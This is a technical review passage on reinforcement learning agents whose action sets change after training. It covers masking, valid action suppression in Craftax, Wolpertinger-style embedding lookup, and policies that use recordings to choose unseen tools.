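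No published experiment seems to have masked a useful action throughout training and then made it available to a policy with fixed weights. OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system, came close when its developers let the trained policy control Buyback, the action of paying to revive a dead hero, which a script had handled until then. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the policy at first used Buyback worse than the script had. Because training continued, the agents began adapting their whole strategy to games in which everyone misused Buyback, and their skill dropped. The developers therefore phased in new actions by slowly raising the share of training games that included them from none to all. *Mix&Match* (2018) and *Growing Action Spaces* (2019) also start with a small action set and expand it, but again during training.

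*NFQ2.0* (2025) does include a test with fixed weights, though without a mask. The researchers trained a value network to swing up and balance a pole on a real cart using three commands: move left, move right or do nothing. They then expanded the set to 33 commands, adding some gentler and some stronger than the originals. The network used both kinds well without further training. Its average error while balancing fell from 1.24 to 0.76 degrees, and it steadied the pole in 64.2 steps instead of 71.4, although the difference in steps is within the variation between runs. This network takes the command as an input, so the 30 new commands did not depend on untrained weights.

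## How training in some states changes an action's score in others

Without a mask, an agent learns to avoid an action that does nothing in the states it visits, and the low score can carry over to unvisited states where the action would help. Zabounidis and colleagues call this effect valid action suppression. They count an action as valid in a state if the state meets the action's preconditions and the action does not cause a disaster. The kitchen robot, for example, may keep ignoring the peeler after someone unlocks its drawer.

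Earlier work had shown that the effects of updates spread between states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) calls changes in a network's outputs for states outside the latest training batch "churn". *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) found that a single update to a value network changed the highest-valued action in about 10 percent of states. In a survey, the median guess was that a change of that size would take 1,000 updates. Unlike suppression, which lowers a score at every step, churn can move it up or down.

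### From the corridor to the staircase

Zabounidis and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with an agent that must walk along a corridor to a staircase and then go down. The action "descend" works only at the staircase. Everywhere else it wastes a step, so training lowers its score. But the score is the product of the state's features and the weights that belong to "descend", and the network uses the same weights at the staircase. The expected change in these weights at each step is

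Δw = η × average over visited states of [ π(a | s) × A(s, a) × φ(s) ],

where η is the learning rate and A(s, a) is the advantage, the action's value minus the average value of the policy's choices in that state.

Suppose the features in the corridor are (2, 1), and the learning rate, probability and advantage multiply to −0.1. The weights then change by (−0.2, −0.1), which lowers the score of "descend" by 0.5 in the corridor. If the features at the staircase are (1, 2), the score falls by 0.4 there, even though the agent has never visited it. If the staircase features are (−1, 2), the score stays the same, and if they are (−2, 1), it rises by 0.3.

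Suppression therefore requires the features of the unvisited state to have a positive dot product with those of the visited states. This condition is easy to meet when the last hidden layer consists of ReLU units. Their outputs are never negative, so one unit that is active both at the staircase and somewhere in the corridor is enough.

The other condition is that the action does badly in the visited states. Its score is only sure to fall if it is worth less there than the policy's average choice, which becomes more likely as the policy improves. The preprint of March 2026 requires only that it be worth less than the best valid action, which is too weak. Suppose slicing is worth 1, reaching for the locked drawer 0 and dropping the bowl −1, and an untrained robot drops the bowl 80 percent of the time and does each of the others 10 percent of the time. Its average choice is worth −0.7. Reaching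 for the drawer is better than that, so its score rises even though slicing is worth more.

### How far the probability can fall

Suppose all n actions start with the same score at the staircase, and let K be the total amount by which training has lowered the score of "descend" there. The changes to all the scores in a state sum to zero, so the other actions have gained K between them. The average of several exponentials is never less than the exponential of their average, so the sum in the softmax formula cannot have shrunk. This gives the bound

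π(descend | staircase) ≤ exp(−K) / n.

With 43 actions, the probability of "descend" starts at 1/43, or 0.023, and a K of 5.4 lowers it to about 0.0001 or less. If a single action, such as "right", had gained all the score that "descend" lost, a K of 4.4 would have been enough.

In the published version of August 2026, Zabounidis and colleagues describe the decay as exponential in the number of training steps. That holds only while each step adds about the same amount to K. The formula for Δw includes the action's probability, so the updates shrink as the agent stops choosing the action. If the staircase had the same features as the corridor and the advantage stayed constant, the probability would eventually fall in inverse proportion to the number of steps. The proof also assumes fixed features, as the researchers acknowledge, but a real network's features change throughout training.

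An entropy bonus might seem to solve the problem, because it pulls harder on an action's score as the probability approaches zero. The preprint derives a floor from this:

exp( −r_max / (β(1 − γ)) ),

where r_max is the largest reward and β is the weight of the bonus. For one of the agents in the experiments, β was 0.01 and gamma was 0.99, and the largest reward for an achievement in the game was 8. The floor is then exp(−80,000), a decimal with more than 34,000 zeros after the point. A larger bonus would raise the floor, but it would also make the agent waste more steps on useless actions everywhere else.

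The bonus also acts too late. Training computes it only in states the agent visits, so it makes no direct correction at a staircase the agent has not reached. The published version therefore calls the bonus "reactive rather than preventive".

### Suppression in two games

The main experiments used Craftax, a survival game that Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) designed to test reinforcement learning. The player gathers materials, makes tools and fights down through nine floors. There are 43 actions, but typically only 5 to 8 are valid in a given state, and an invalid action uses up a time step. To descend, the player must stand on a ladder and have killed at least eight monsters on that floor. The other main test was a task from MiniHack, a set of small environments based on the dungeon game NetHack. In this task, the agent has 11 actions and must open doors to reach a staircase.

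Zabounidis and colleagues trained agents for a billion steps in Craftax, with and without action masks. Without a mask, the probability of "descend" in states where it was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million steps, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million steps. In MiniHack, the probability of opening a door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. The masked agents gave both actions a probability of roughly 0.5 to 1 where they were valid.

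Caution could also explain a low probability of descending. Matthews and colleagues found that, under an earlier version of the rewards, agents usually died soon after descending and learned to avoid the dungeons. But the masked agents did descend in the same game with the same rewards, so suppression is the better explanation. The unmasked agents' low rate of valid actions early in training is weaker evidence of suppression. They chose a valid action less than 15 percent of the time, but random choices would do about as well, since only 12 to 19 percent of the actions are valid.

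The unmasked agents eventually recovered. In one run, where the agent also learned to predict which actions were valid, the probability of "descend" rose sharply after 125 to 150 million steps. By the end of training, the unmasked agents were not far behind the masked ones (see the first two rows of the table). The feedforward network has no memory, the recurrent one has a simple memory, and the hybrid combines a Transformer layer with five layers of another memory design.

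| Average return in Craftax | Feedforward | Recurrent | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested without masks | 26.9 | 36.7 | 43.9 |
| Trained and tested with true masks | 30.4 | 38.3 | 45.6 |
| Trained with true masks, tested without them | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Trained to predict validity as well, tested with true masks | 28.7 | 38.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained to predict validity as well, tested with predicted masks | 28.6 | 36.4 | 43.2 |

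The peeler's score recovers only with further training, though. If the designers freeze the robot's weights before unlocking the drawer, the score stays the same. A designer who plans to add an action later should mask it until then instead of leaving it available but useless. The masked action's weights will be untrained, but training will not have pushed its score down.

### Masked agents without their masks

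When a mask blocks an action in only some states, shared features can cause the opposite error. A masked agent learns about "descend" only on ladders, where it is often a good move. As the action's score rises there, the shared features also raise it in other states, where the mask prevents any correction. In the hybrid network, masked agents gave "descend" a probability of about 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was invalid.

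Zabounidis and colleagues tested how well the network distinguished states where an action was valid from states where it was not by measuring the correlation between its features in the two kinds of state. The correlation stayed at about 0.8 to 1.0 in masked agents but eventually fell to about 0.3 for "descend" in unmasked agents. They treat such correlations as confirmation that the bound is tight, but confirming that would require measuring K and comparing the bound with the actual probability. A correlation also ignores the average level of the features, which affects the product in the formula for suppression.

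The masked agents' return fell to −0.9 when the researchers withdrew the true masks, but it is not entirely clear what replaced them. These agents had no trained validity predictor, so they ran either with no mask or with masks from a predictor with random weights. The results are listed under predicted masks, which suggests a random predictor. However, the text describes the masks as removed, and the appendix attributes the collapse to the lack of a classification head, the part of the network that would predict validity. The agents trained without masks also lacked this head, and their returns were identical under true and predicted masks. Random masks would almost certainly have changed those returns, so it is more likely that no mask was used, although the identical numbers could also come from a single test entered twice.

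If the final test used a random filter, the filter might have blocked walking or gathering wood, and even an excellent policy would then fail. Only a test with no mask shows what the policy does by itself. The probabilities of 0.3 to 0.5 for an invalid "descend" are better evidence of the policy's own behavior, because they do not depend on how the final test filtered actions.

A return of −0.9 is extremely low. The player has at most nine health points and loses 0.1 in reward for each one lost, so a player who dies without a single achievement gets −0.9. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, the game that Craftax extends, which has nearly the same reward rules. An agent that acts at random in Crafter averages a return of 2.1.

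Choosing "descend" half the time would not explain this, since the agent could still make useful moves on the other half of its steps. But Craftax has many actions that are usually worth taking whenever they are valid, such as making a better pickaxe, and masked training may have raised all their scores. If ten such actions each scored 5 points more than the five actions needed for walking and gathering, the agent would walk or gather only about once in 300 steps. An invalid action changes little in the game, so the agent would probably repeat it.

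Huang and Ontañón's strategy-game agents, by contrast, kept 43 to 84 percent of their return without a mask. The most likely reason for the difference is that their mask blocked many map locations in every state, so training had not raised those locations' scores in any state. Their mask was also incomplete, so the agents could learn to avoid some invalid commands. These agents lost only time when they wasted a move, whereas a Craftax player who wastes moves gets hungry and comes under attack. The Craftax agents also trained for 2,000 times as many steps, so their scores had longer to drift. Neither team ran an experiment that separates these causes.

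### Predicting which actions are valid

To address this, Zabounidis and colleagues add a small output for each action that predicts, from the shared features, whether the action is valid in the current state. The agent still trains with true masks, but training on the prediction error also changes the shared features, so those for a ladder and a corridor become different. When the true masks are unavailable, the agent blocks every action whose estimated chance of being valid is 50 percent or less.

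The predictors were right about 99 percent of the time, but with 43 actions this still means one error every two or three states. Blocking a valid action that the policy would choose half the time can ruin an episode, while blocking one it would almost never choose has little effect. The researchers therefore weighted each error by how much it would change the policy's probabilities. With this weighting, the hybrid agents reached 43.2 under predicted masks, compared with 21.2 under a standard loss that concentrates on hard examples but treats all actions alike.

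A return of 43.2 is still slightly below the 43.9 of hybrid agents trained without masks, and those agents need no predictor. Unlike in those agents, though, "descend" never goes through the long period of suppression. The extra training also raised the hybrid agents' return under true masks from 45.6 to 48.8, but the other two networks showed no such gain.

The method needs correct validity labels throughout training. The researchers computed these labels from hand-written copies of the game's rules, and they expect noisy or incomplete labels to make the predictor worse. Their agents received the game state as a list of symbols and numbers, and the researchers caution that features learned from pixels may behave differently.

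Predicting validity could make it harder for a policy to use an action that is new in every state. While the peeler is locked in the drawer, every training example labels it "invalid", so the predictor can reach perfect accuracy on the peeler by always predicting "invalid". After someone unlocks the drawer, the predicted mask would still block the peeler, even if the policy gave it a high score. The designers would have to switch off the prediction for the peeler or retrain the predictor with examples where the drawer is open.

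## Action embeddings and nearest-neighbour lookup

Untrained and suppressed scores both arise in networks where each action has its own weights. A policy can avoid such weights by outputting coordinates instead of scores. The designers give each action a position in an embedding space, the network outputs a point in that space, and the agent takes a real action close to that point. To add a peeler, the designers add a row to the table of positions and leave the network unchanged.

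### The Wolpertinger method

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues called their version of this idea Wolpertinger. It uses two networks, an actor that outputs the point and a critic that estimates values. In each state s, the agent chooses an action in three steps:

1. The actor outputs a point â, the "proto-action". There is usually no real action exactly at that point.
2. A search finds the k real actions closest to â.
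3. The critic estimates the value Q(s, a) of each of these k actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimate.

The critic learns from stored steps, each of which records the real action the agent took. Its target is the reward plus the discounted value of the action that the three-step policy would take next. Training then adjusts the actor's weights to move â in the direction in which the critic's estimate rises fastest. The actor therefore relies on the critic's estimates at points between real actions, even though the critic trains only on real actions.

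The third step is there because the closest action may be a bad one. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues analyse a simple case in which each action near â is bad with probability p. A bad action is worth c less than the value at â, and any other action is equally likely to be worth anything from b less to b more. The best possible action is then worth b more than the value at â, and the best of k actions is expected to fall short of it by

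p^k (c − b) + [2b / (k + 1)] × (1 − p^(k+1)) / (1 − p).

With p = 0.2, b = 1 and c = 3, the shortfall at k = 1 is 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6. It falls to 0.91 at k = 2, 0.42 at k = 5 and about 0.23 at k = 10. At k = 10 there is almost no risk that all the candidates are bad, and doubling k to 20 reduces the shortfall by only another 0.11. The lemma assumes that the critic ranks the k actions correctly.

The k needed in practice depended on the task. In one test, the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart by choosing among a million forces. It learned a good policy with k = 1, but with k = 5,000 it trained at 0.6 steps per second instead of 18 and did not converge in the time available. In another test, the agent had to cross a 50-by-50 grid with puddles by choosing among 1,048,576 plans, each a sequence of 20 moves right or down. It did nearly as well as possible with k = 1, and ran up to 1,250 times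 as fast as an agent that scored every plan.

The third test was a simulated recommender system with up to 13,138 items, based on data from a live service. In some states, the agent needed to recommend one particular item that was rarely useful elsewhere. On the largest version, it failed to learn when it considered only the nearest item (k = 1). Scoring the nearest 5 or 10 percent of the items worked about as well as scoring them all.

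### Adding a row to the table

Suppose the kitchen robot's designers describe each tool by its length and sharpness on scales from 0 to 10. The knife is at (8, 9), the spoon at (6, 1) and the whisk at (9, 0). When there is a carrot on the board, the trained actor outputs (6, 7). The knife is the closest tool, at a distance of 2.8, so with k = 1 the robot picks it up.

The designers now add a peeler at (5, 7), at a distance of only 1. The robot immediately switches to the peeler in this state, although neither network has changed. With k = 1 it doesn't use the critic, so it will choose the peeler whenever that is the tool nearest the actor's output, however good the knife was in that state.

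When there is soup on the stove, the actor outputs (7, 1). The spoon is 1 unit from that point, the whisk 2.2 and the peeler 6.3. With k = 2, the critic compares only the spoon and the whisk, so the robot cannot choose the peeler even if the critic would have given it the highest value.

A new action is therefore chosen only if it lies near a point the actor already outputs and, when k is larger than 1, has the highest estimated value among the k candidates. The critic estimates this value from the new action's coordinates, using a function fitted to the old actions. The estimate relies on the smoothness assumption discussed earlier, and the critic outputs it as a single number without an uncertainty interval.

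The estimate may well be too high. During training, the actor's output moves towards points where the critic's estimate is high, and these may lie in gaps between the old tools. Hoppe and colleagues point out that the critic is inaccurate there because it trains only on valid actions. A peeler that falls in such a gap gets the high estimate too.

### Misleading neighbours and unused regions

Actions with similar embeddings can have very different effects. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues introduced the critic's comparison partly to separate such actions. This works for old actions because the critic has trained on their results, but it has not trained on the peeler or a letter opener. If the letter opener is as long as the peeler and nearly as sharp, a smooth critic would give them almost the same value.

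In *Dynamic Neighborhood Construction for Structured Large Discrete Action Spaces*, Akkerman, Luy and colleagues (2023) show how much comparing neighbouring actions can matter for old actions. They added a tile to a maze that takes 20 points from the agent and sends it back to the start, so two almost identical moves can have very different values. A method that only rounded the actor's output to a real action learned erratically, while methods that compared several neighbours did better.

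The actor may also never output a point near the new action. Jain, Kosaka and colleagues explain in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (2024) that nearest-neighbour lookup creates many local maxima in the Q-function, and an actor that follows the gradient can get stuck at a poor one. To test this, they trained an agent with three actors until it performed well, then removed two of them. The remaining actor did much worse with the same critic, so the critic did not cause the drop.

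They address this by training the actors in sequence. Each additional actor trains on a version of the landscape that raises every value below the best one found so far to that level, which removes the lower peaks. The agent then takes the proposal with the highest estimated value. This did better than Wolpertinger on recommenders with 10,000 items, but the Wolpertinger agents considered only three neighbours, or 0.03 percent of the items. We can't tell from this result how the method compares with a Wolpertinger agent that considers the much longer candidate lists Dulac-Arnold and colleagues used.

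Additional actors don't necessarily help with a new action, because they also learned where to search from the old actions. If the kitchen gets its first blowtorch, the actors might never output a point near its embedding. Random exploration around an actor's output may not reach it either. *Exploring Large Action Sets with Hyperspherical Embeddings using von Mises-Fisher Sampling* (2025) warns that an agent restricted to a fixed radius could miss relevant actions outside it.

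Designers can remove the restriction by setting k to the total number of actions, so that the critic scores all of them. The earlier test in which a cart-and-pole controller made good use of 30 added commands worked this way. But scoring every action gives up the speed that lookup was meant to provide, and the critic can then select actions far from any it trained on, where its errors are likely to be largest.

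### Given and learned embeddings

The embeddings so far have come from the designers. In the puddle task, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues wrote each move in a 20-move plan, "down" or "right", as a pair of digits and joined the pairs into a list of 40 numbers. Anyone can compute a new plan's embedding the same way before an agent has tried the plan. But the embedding may not be useful, because two plans that differ in a single move have similar embeddings even if one leads around a puddle and the other leads through it.

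Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Action Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, instead learn embeddings from what actions do. They train a model to look at two successive states, s and s′, and work out which action the agent took in between. This is known as an inverse-dynamics objective. One part of the model, g, turns the two states into an embedding e, and another part, f, turns the embedding into an action. Training minimizes

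−log P(a | s, s′), where P(a | s, s′) = ∫ f(a | e) g(e | s, s′) de.

If a carrot has its skin in one state and not in the next, the model must infer which tool removed the skin. Tools that cause similar changes end up with similar embeddings. The policy then learns to output an embedding, which the function f converts into an action in place of the nearest-neighbour search.

This objective doesn't use rewards, so the model can start learning from random behaviour before the agent has achieved anything. However, two tools that have the same effect on the carrot can get similar embeddings even if one costs much more to run.

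Chandak and colleagues first tested the method in a maze where the agent could switch each of 12 actuators on or off, giving 4,096 combinations. The learned embeddings reflected the direction and distance of the resulting movement. For instance, combinations whose actuators pushed in opposite directions had embeddings near the centre because they barely moved the agent.

Two further experiments used simulated users built from the click records of two commercial products. In one, an agent recommended video tutorials from a set of 1,498. In the other, an agent suggested media-editor tools from a set of 1,843. The tutorial agent's returns were up to twice those of standard policy-gradient agents, and the tool agent's were up to three times as high.

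Before training, Chandak and colleagues discarded every tutorial and tool with fewer than 100 clicks. A newly added item has no clicks, so it has caused none of the recorded changes, and training cannot move its embedding towards those of similar items. The method can learn that a peeler resembles a knife only after someone has used the peeler.

In *Transfer with Action Embeddings for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) train a model to predict the next state from the current state and the action's embedding. When the agent's action set changes but the state representation doesn't, they freeze this model and fit embeddings for the new actions to the state changes those actions cause. This places old and new actions in the same space, so the old policy can look up the closest new action. The agent must still practise with the new actions to supply the data, and Chen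 and colleagues also fine-tune the policy. Jain, Szot and Lim avoid practice in the task by supplying recordings of the new actions in advance.

### Searching without a table

A lookup table becomes impossible when an action combines many separate choices. Dynamic neighbourhood construction, a method by Akkerman and colleagues, handles this case for actions that form a regular grid, such as order quantities for the items in a warehouse. It rounds the actor's output to a grid point and creates neighbours by changing one coordinate at a time. With 40 items and changes of one unit up or down, there are 80 neighbours. The critic scores them, and the search moves to a good one and repeats, occasionally accepting a worse action to avoid getting stuck.

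The method handled up to 10⁷³ actions, about the number of ways to choose one of 67 stock levels for each of 40 items. In the inventory management tests, it was the only method that learned a good policy, while Wolpertinger and the method of Chandak and colleagues ran out of memory. In a simple maze with 4,096 actions, it did no better than rounding.

Hoppe and colleagues' distance-guided reinforcement learning (2026) changes several coordinates at once. It draws random candidates from a box around the actor's output, with closer values more likely, and the critic chooses among them. With ten coordinates and a radius of 2, the box contains 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) actions, of which the agent scores 20. Changing at most one coordinate would allow only 41 actions.

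The actor's training also differs from Wolpertinger's. The program scatters 40 points around the actor's output and rounds each to a real action. It then averages these actions, giving much more weight to those with high estimated values, and moves the actor's output towards the average. The critic therefore only has to evaluate real actions.

The benefit depended on the task. In a maze with 17¹⁰ actions and shuffled actuators, the median return was 9.29, compared with 5.59 for dynamic neighbourhood construction. When the actuators were in their natural order, both methods scored about 9.7. The improvement was 9 percent in the largest test, an inventory task with about 10³⁶ actions. The time per step stayed at about 3 milliseconds in mazes with 5⁵ to 50⁵⁰ actions, while dynamic neighbourhood construction slowed from 13 to 80 milliseconds.

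Both methods can reach a new value on an existing coordinate, such as a larger order quantity, if it is close enough to the actor's output. If the new value is two steps away and Hoppe and colleagues' radius is 2, each candidate includes it with a probability of 1/9, so at least one of 20 candidates will include it about 91 percent of the time. With the same radius, no candidate can include a value three steps away. A new item in the warehouse would need its own coordinate, for which the trained actor has no output.

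### Tests with added actions

Dulac-Arnold, Chandak, Akkerman, Jain, Kosaka and their colleagues tested their methods on large but fixed action sets. Their results show that an agent can learn from one action about similar ones during training, when it can still try them and correct its mistakes. The results do not show how well a frozen policy uses an action added after training.

Hoppe and colleagues tested frozen policies in the maze experiment described near the start. Their method worked with two extra actuators in their natural order but not with four. Dynamic neighbourhood construction failed even with two, its reward falling from 9.57 to −4.45.

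This test may have changed the old actions as well as adding new ones, though. The original maze had four evenly spaced directions, 90 degrees apart, plus an option to do nothing. If six directions are also evenly spaced, they are 60 degrees apart, so some of the old directions disappear. The method also stretches the actor's output to fit the length of the list. If it did so here, an output that used to select one direction would now select another about 30 degrees away. With four extra actuators, the error would be 45 degrees. The agents may have failed because their old outputs now selected different directions, rather than because they misjudged the new options.

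Terranova, Cabellos-Aparicio and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Latent RL Actions*, tested nearest-neighbour lookup on problems about graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges. The lookup took only the single nearest action (k = 1). An action might be to visit a node or to send traffic along a path. A separate network, trained in advance to reconstruct graphs, computes each action's embedding from the features and connections of the nodes involved, so a node the agent has never seen gets an embedding immediately.

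Each agent trained on one small, medium or large graph, or on a varied set of graphs, and was then tested on new graphs without further training. The table shows the range of scores across these four kinds of training. A score of 1 roughly matches the best solution found by an extensive heuristic search. "Numbered outputs" is a network with one output per action number, so the same output can mean unrelated actions in different graphs. All three methods could choose only valid actions.

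| Score on new graphs | Nearest-neighbour lookup | Scoring every action | Numbered outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest round trip | 0.60–0.78 | 0.79–0.99 | 0.47–0.50 |
| Smallest set of nodes touching every edge | 0.01–0.70 | 0.00–0.40 | 0.36–0.39 |
| Splitting a graph to cut the most edges | 0.91–0.94 | 0.21–0.91 | 0.87–0.91 |
| Placing virtual machines | 0.76–0.79 | 0.02–0.29 | 0.70–0.74 |
| Predicting cyber-attack paths | 0.60–0.67 | 0.19–0.34 | 0.61–0.67 |
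| Setting routing weights | 0.89–0.95 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.81–0.86 |
| Routing traffic | 0.79–0.85 | 0.49–0.66 | 0.79–0.81 |

Lookup did well on most tasks, but a high score doesn't always show that the embeddings carried over. On cyber-attack paths, numbered outputs did just as well even though each output's meaning changes from graph to graph, so an agent can apparently reach 0.6 on that task without information about what its actions are. The round trip is better evidence, because both methods that use embeddings clearly beat numbered outputs there. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because Terranova and colleagues kept the best of five attempts on each graph.

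The lookup agents scored close to zero on the second task unless they had trained on a small graph. This was probably mostly because they failed to learn the task, since their average score was only 0.18 higher on the graphs they had trained on. On the other tasks, their scores dropped by 0.03 to 0.17 from training graphs to new ones.

Every graph in these experiments had an entirely new set of actions, so the agent never had to choose between a familiar action and an unfamiliar one. The robot with a new peeler and an old knife has to make that choice using a critic that has trained with the knife but not the peeler.

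## Choosing unseen actions from recordings of what they do

A network that scores tools from their descriptions needs a description of the peeler. Designers can write one by hand if they know which properties matter, or fit one to the results of practice in the task. Jain and colleagues compute the description from recordings of what the peeler does, made in advance and outside the task.

In their definition of the problem, an agent trains on one set of actions. The designers then freeze its weights and test it on a second set that has no action in common with the first. Each test episode offers a group of actions A drawn from the second set, and the goal is a policy with the highest expected return over all such groups:

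The expected discounted return is E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ], where A is a set drawn from the unseen actions and the policy π(a | s, A) chooses each action.

The agent gets only recordings of the second set and no practice with it. As in the graph experiments, every option is new, so the agent never has to choose between a familiar tool and an unfamiliar one.

### From a set of recordings to one embedding

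An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from that list. Jain and colleagues use a hierarchical variational autoencoder, which compresses at two levels. It first turns each recording of a tool into a list of numbers, averages the lists and computes a single embedding c from the average. A second encoder then uses c to compute a separate code z for each recording. Finally, a decoder tries to rebuild each recording o from its own z and the shared c. For a tool with the set of recordings O, training maximizes the expected value of

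Σ_o [ log p(o | z, c) − KL( q(z | o, c) ‖ p(z | c) ) ] − KL( q(c | O) ‖ p(c) ).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The two KL terms penalize codes and embeddings that deviate from a reference distribution, which limits how much information they can carry.

All recordings of a tool share c, so c tends to hold what they have in common, such as the slope of a ramp. Whatever differs between recordings, such as the direction a ball came from, goes into z.

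A simpler method would encode each recording separately and average the results, but that can lose information. Suppose one tool deflects half the balls 2 units left and half 2 units right, while another lets every ball go straight. The average deflection is 0 for both. An encoder that has to rebuild all the recordings from an averaged list can learn to include the size of the deflection, which averages 2 for the first tool and 0 for the second. Jain and colleagues plotted the embeddings of unseen tools and found that tools of the same kind formed clusters with the two-level encoder and were less organized with the simpler one.

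The trained encoder can process recordings of a new tool without further training. The policies did about as well when the encoder had also trained on recordings of the test actions as when it had not, so new recordings were not a serious problem for the encoder. Videos worked about as well as lists of coordinates.

### Scoring the embeddings

The policy encodes the state once, then scores each available action by running a small network on that encoding and the action's embedding. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the kitchen robot gets three tools it has never used, and their embeddings score 2, 0 and −1, it will choose them 84, 11 and 4 percent of the time.

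In some tasks, the agent must also decide where to put the tool. A separate output chooses the position from the state alone. Adding the chosen tool as an input made little difference to the success rate, although it might be expected to help with unfamiliar tools.

### Three guards against memorizing the training actions

A policy that works from embeddings can still memorize its training tools. A tool's embedding has up to 128 numbers, enough to identify the tool, so the network can learn that a particular embedding is good without learning why. This gets worse once the policy favours a few tools, because most of its further experience then comes from those tools.

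Jain and colleagues therefore offer only a random subset of the training actions in each episode. In their tool puzzles, each episode offers 50 of roughly 1,050 training tools, so any tool the policy relies on is available in only about one episode in 21. The policy must use different tools in the other episodes, which encourages it to learn what makes a tool useful.

They also add an entropy bonus so that the policy gains experience with more of the tools in each subset. Too large a bonus would lower the policy's task reward, and they tuned its size separately for each environment.

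The last guard is a validation set, a group of actions that the policy neither trains on nor faces in the final test. The researchers test the policy on these actions during training and keep the version that does best. They also use these actions to choose the size of the bonus and of the subsets. Validation helps because a policy that has begun to memorize can keep improving on its training actions while it gets worse on others, as the learning curves show for some of the experiments without the other guards.

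### Four test environments

Jain and colleagues built four environments and split the actions in each into about 50 percent for training, 25 percent for validation and 25 percent for testing.

| Environment | Actions | Information about each action | Actions offered per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid maze | 1,024 skills of five moves each | 1,024 runs in an empty grid | 50 |
| Recommendation | 10,000 products | 16 given numbers, no recordings | 500 |
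| CREATE tool puzzles | 2,111 tools | 1,024 paths of a test ball | 50 |
| Block stacking | 810 shapes | 1,024 images from different angles | 20 |

In the grid maze, the agent must get through the single opening in a wall of lava and reach the far corner using at most ten skills. In the recommendation task, the agent suggests products to a simulated user whose tastes drift and earns 1 point per click.

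CREATE is a set of 12 physics puzzles in which the agent places ramps, trampolines, cannons, fans and other tools to steer a ball to a goal. The agent can place up to 30 tools, and balls keep moving while it places them. To record what each tool does, a script launched a test ball at it from various positions, varying the angle and speed. In the stacking task, the agent drops up to ten blocks to build a tower, and its reward is half the height of the highest block plus half the average height of all the blocks.

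The environments differ in how new the test actions are. In an open grid, the 1,024 grid skills lead to only 36 different end points, so with a random split, more than 99 percent of the unseen skills end where some training skill ends. The path still matters near the lava, but an unseen skill is rarely very different from every training skill.

In the main CREATE tests, the researchers divided most kinds of tool between training and testing by angle. A policy might train with ramps at 15 and 45 degrees and then be tested with one at 30. Much of the main result therefore concerns actions that lie between familiar ones, where a network's predictions are usually most reliable.

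### How well the policies did

Jain and colleagues compared their method with three alternatives on six tasks, three of them CREATE puzzles. Their method did best on the unseen actions in all six tasks. They averaged results over 5,000 episodes and at least five training runs.

Policies using the simpler encoder did worse on both training and unseen actions, which suggests that its embeddings made the task harder to learn. Nearest-neighbour lookup also did poorly in training, probably because closeness in a space built from recordings has little to do with what the task requires. However, this version took the single closest action, without a critic to compare several candidates, so the result does not rule out the full Wolpertinger method.

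The third alternative was an ordinary network with one output per training action. At test time, the program replaced the network's choice with the new action whose embedding was closest. These policies did very well in training but poorly on unseen actions. The swap ignores the state, even though a small difference between two ramps may be harmless in one puzzle and send the ball past the goal in another.

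Removing the random subsets raised scores on the training actions but led to weak scores on unseen ones in all the tasks. The rise is partly because a policy that always has every training action available can always use the ones it relies on most. The weak scores on unseen actions are therefore better evidence that the subsets prevent memorizing.

The evidence for the entropy bonus is less clear. Policies trained without it usually did worse on both training and unseen actions, which Jain and colleagues attribute to poorer exploration. In those tasks, the bonus seems to have helped the policy learn the task, which in turn improved its use of new actions. The recommendation task was the only one where policies without the bonus did well on the training products but much worse on unseen ones. The researchers did not test a version without the validation set, so how much the validation set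 helped is unknown.

The method can reduce retraining when new actions are added. For one set of new tools in a puzzle called Push, a policy trained from scratch needed about 3 million steps to match what the frozen policy achieved immediately. An ordinary policy that kept its earlier layers and relearned its last one needed over 1 million. But the frozen policy had already been trained for 60 million steps, 20 times as many as training from scratch on the new tools took. Learning the original tools would have taken some of those steps anyway, and the run may have been longer than necessary. Still, the method makes most sense where the action set changes often.

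### When the new actions are less familiar

In another experiment, Jain and colleagues controlled how much the test tools differed from the training tools. They trained policies on 762 CREATE tools whose angles were at least 15 degrees apart and drew the test tools from a much larger collection. The encoder had been trained on the whole collection, so any drop in performance came from the policy.

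In experiments described in *Decision Making in Complex Action Spaces* (Jain, 2024), the smallest angle between a test tool and the most similar training tool ranged from 4 to 14 degrees, the smallest distance between their embeddings from 1 to 5 units, and the share of unseen tools in the available set from 0 to 80 percent. Success fell gradually as each of the three increased.

The result for distance is the most useful one for a designer, because anyone with the recordings can compute the distance before the policy uses the tool. But it gives only a rough warning, since the success rates are averages over many sets of tools, and a single new tool can fail even if it is close to a familiar one.

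The mixed sets come closest to the case of adding new tools to familiar ones, but they don't show whether a policy will use the new tools when it has familiar ones. In a set of 50 tools with 80 percent unseen, ten are still familiar. A policy that avoided every unseen tool could often solve the puzzle with those ten, and its success would also fall gradually as their number shrank. Jain and colleagues do not report how often the policies chose unseen tools. In the main tests, every tool was unseen, so a policy could succeed only by using new ones.

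A harder test held out whole classes of tools. The policies were trained with ramps, trampolines, balls, seesaws, cannons and buckets, then tested with fans, conveyor belts, funnels, levers and triangles. The gap between training and test performance grew, but the policies still did reasonably well on all three puzzles. They often correctly inferred from the recordings which way a fan or a belt would push the ball. Some failures came from misjudging a belt's direction, and others from misplacing a tool.

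However, the validation tools came from the same classes as the test tools, so the test was not completely blind. The researchers kept the version of the policy that did best with some fans and belts, then tested it with others. A designer with no fans or belts to validate on could not select a policy this way and might end up with a worse one.

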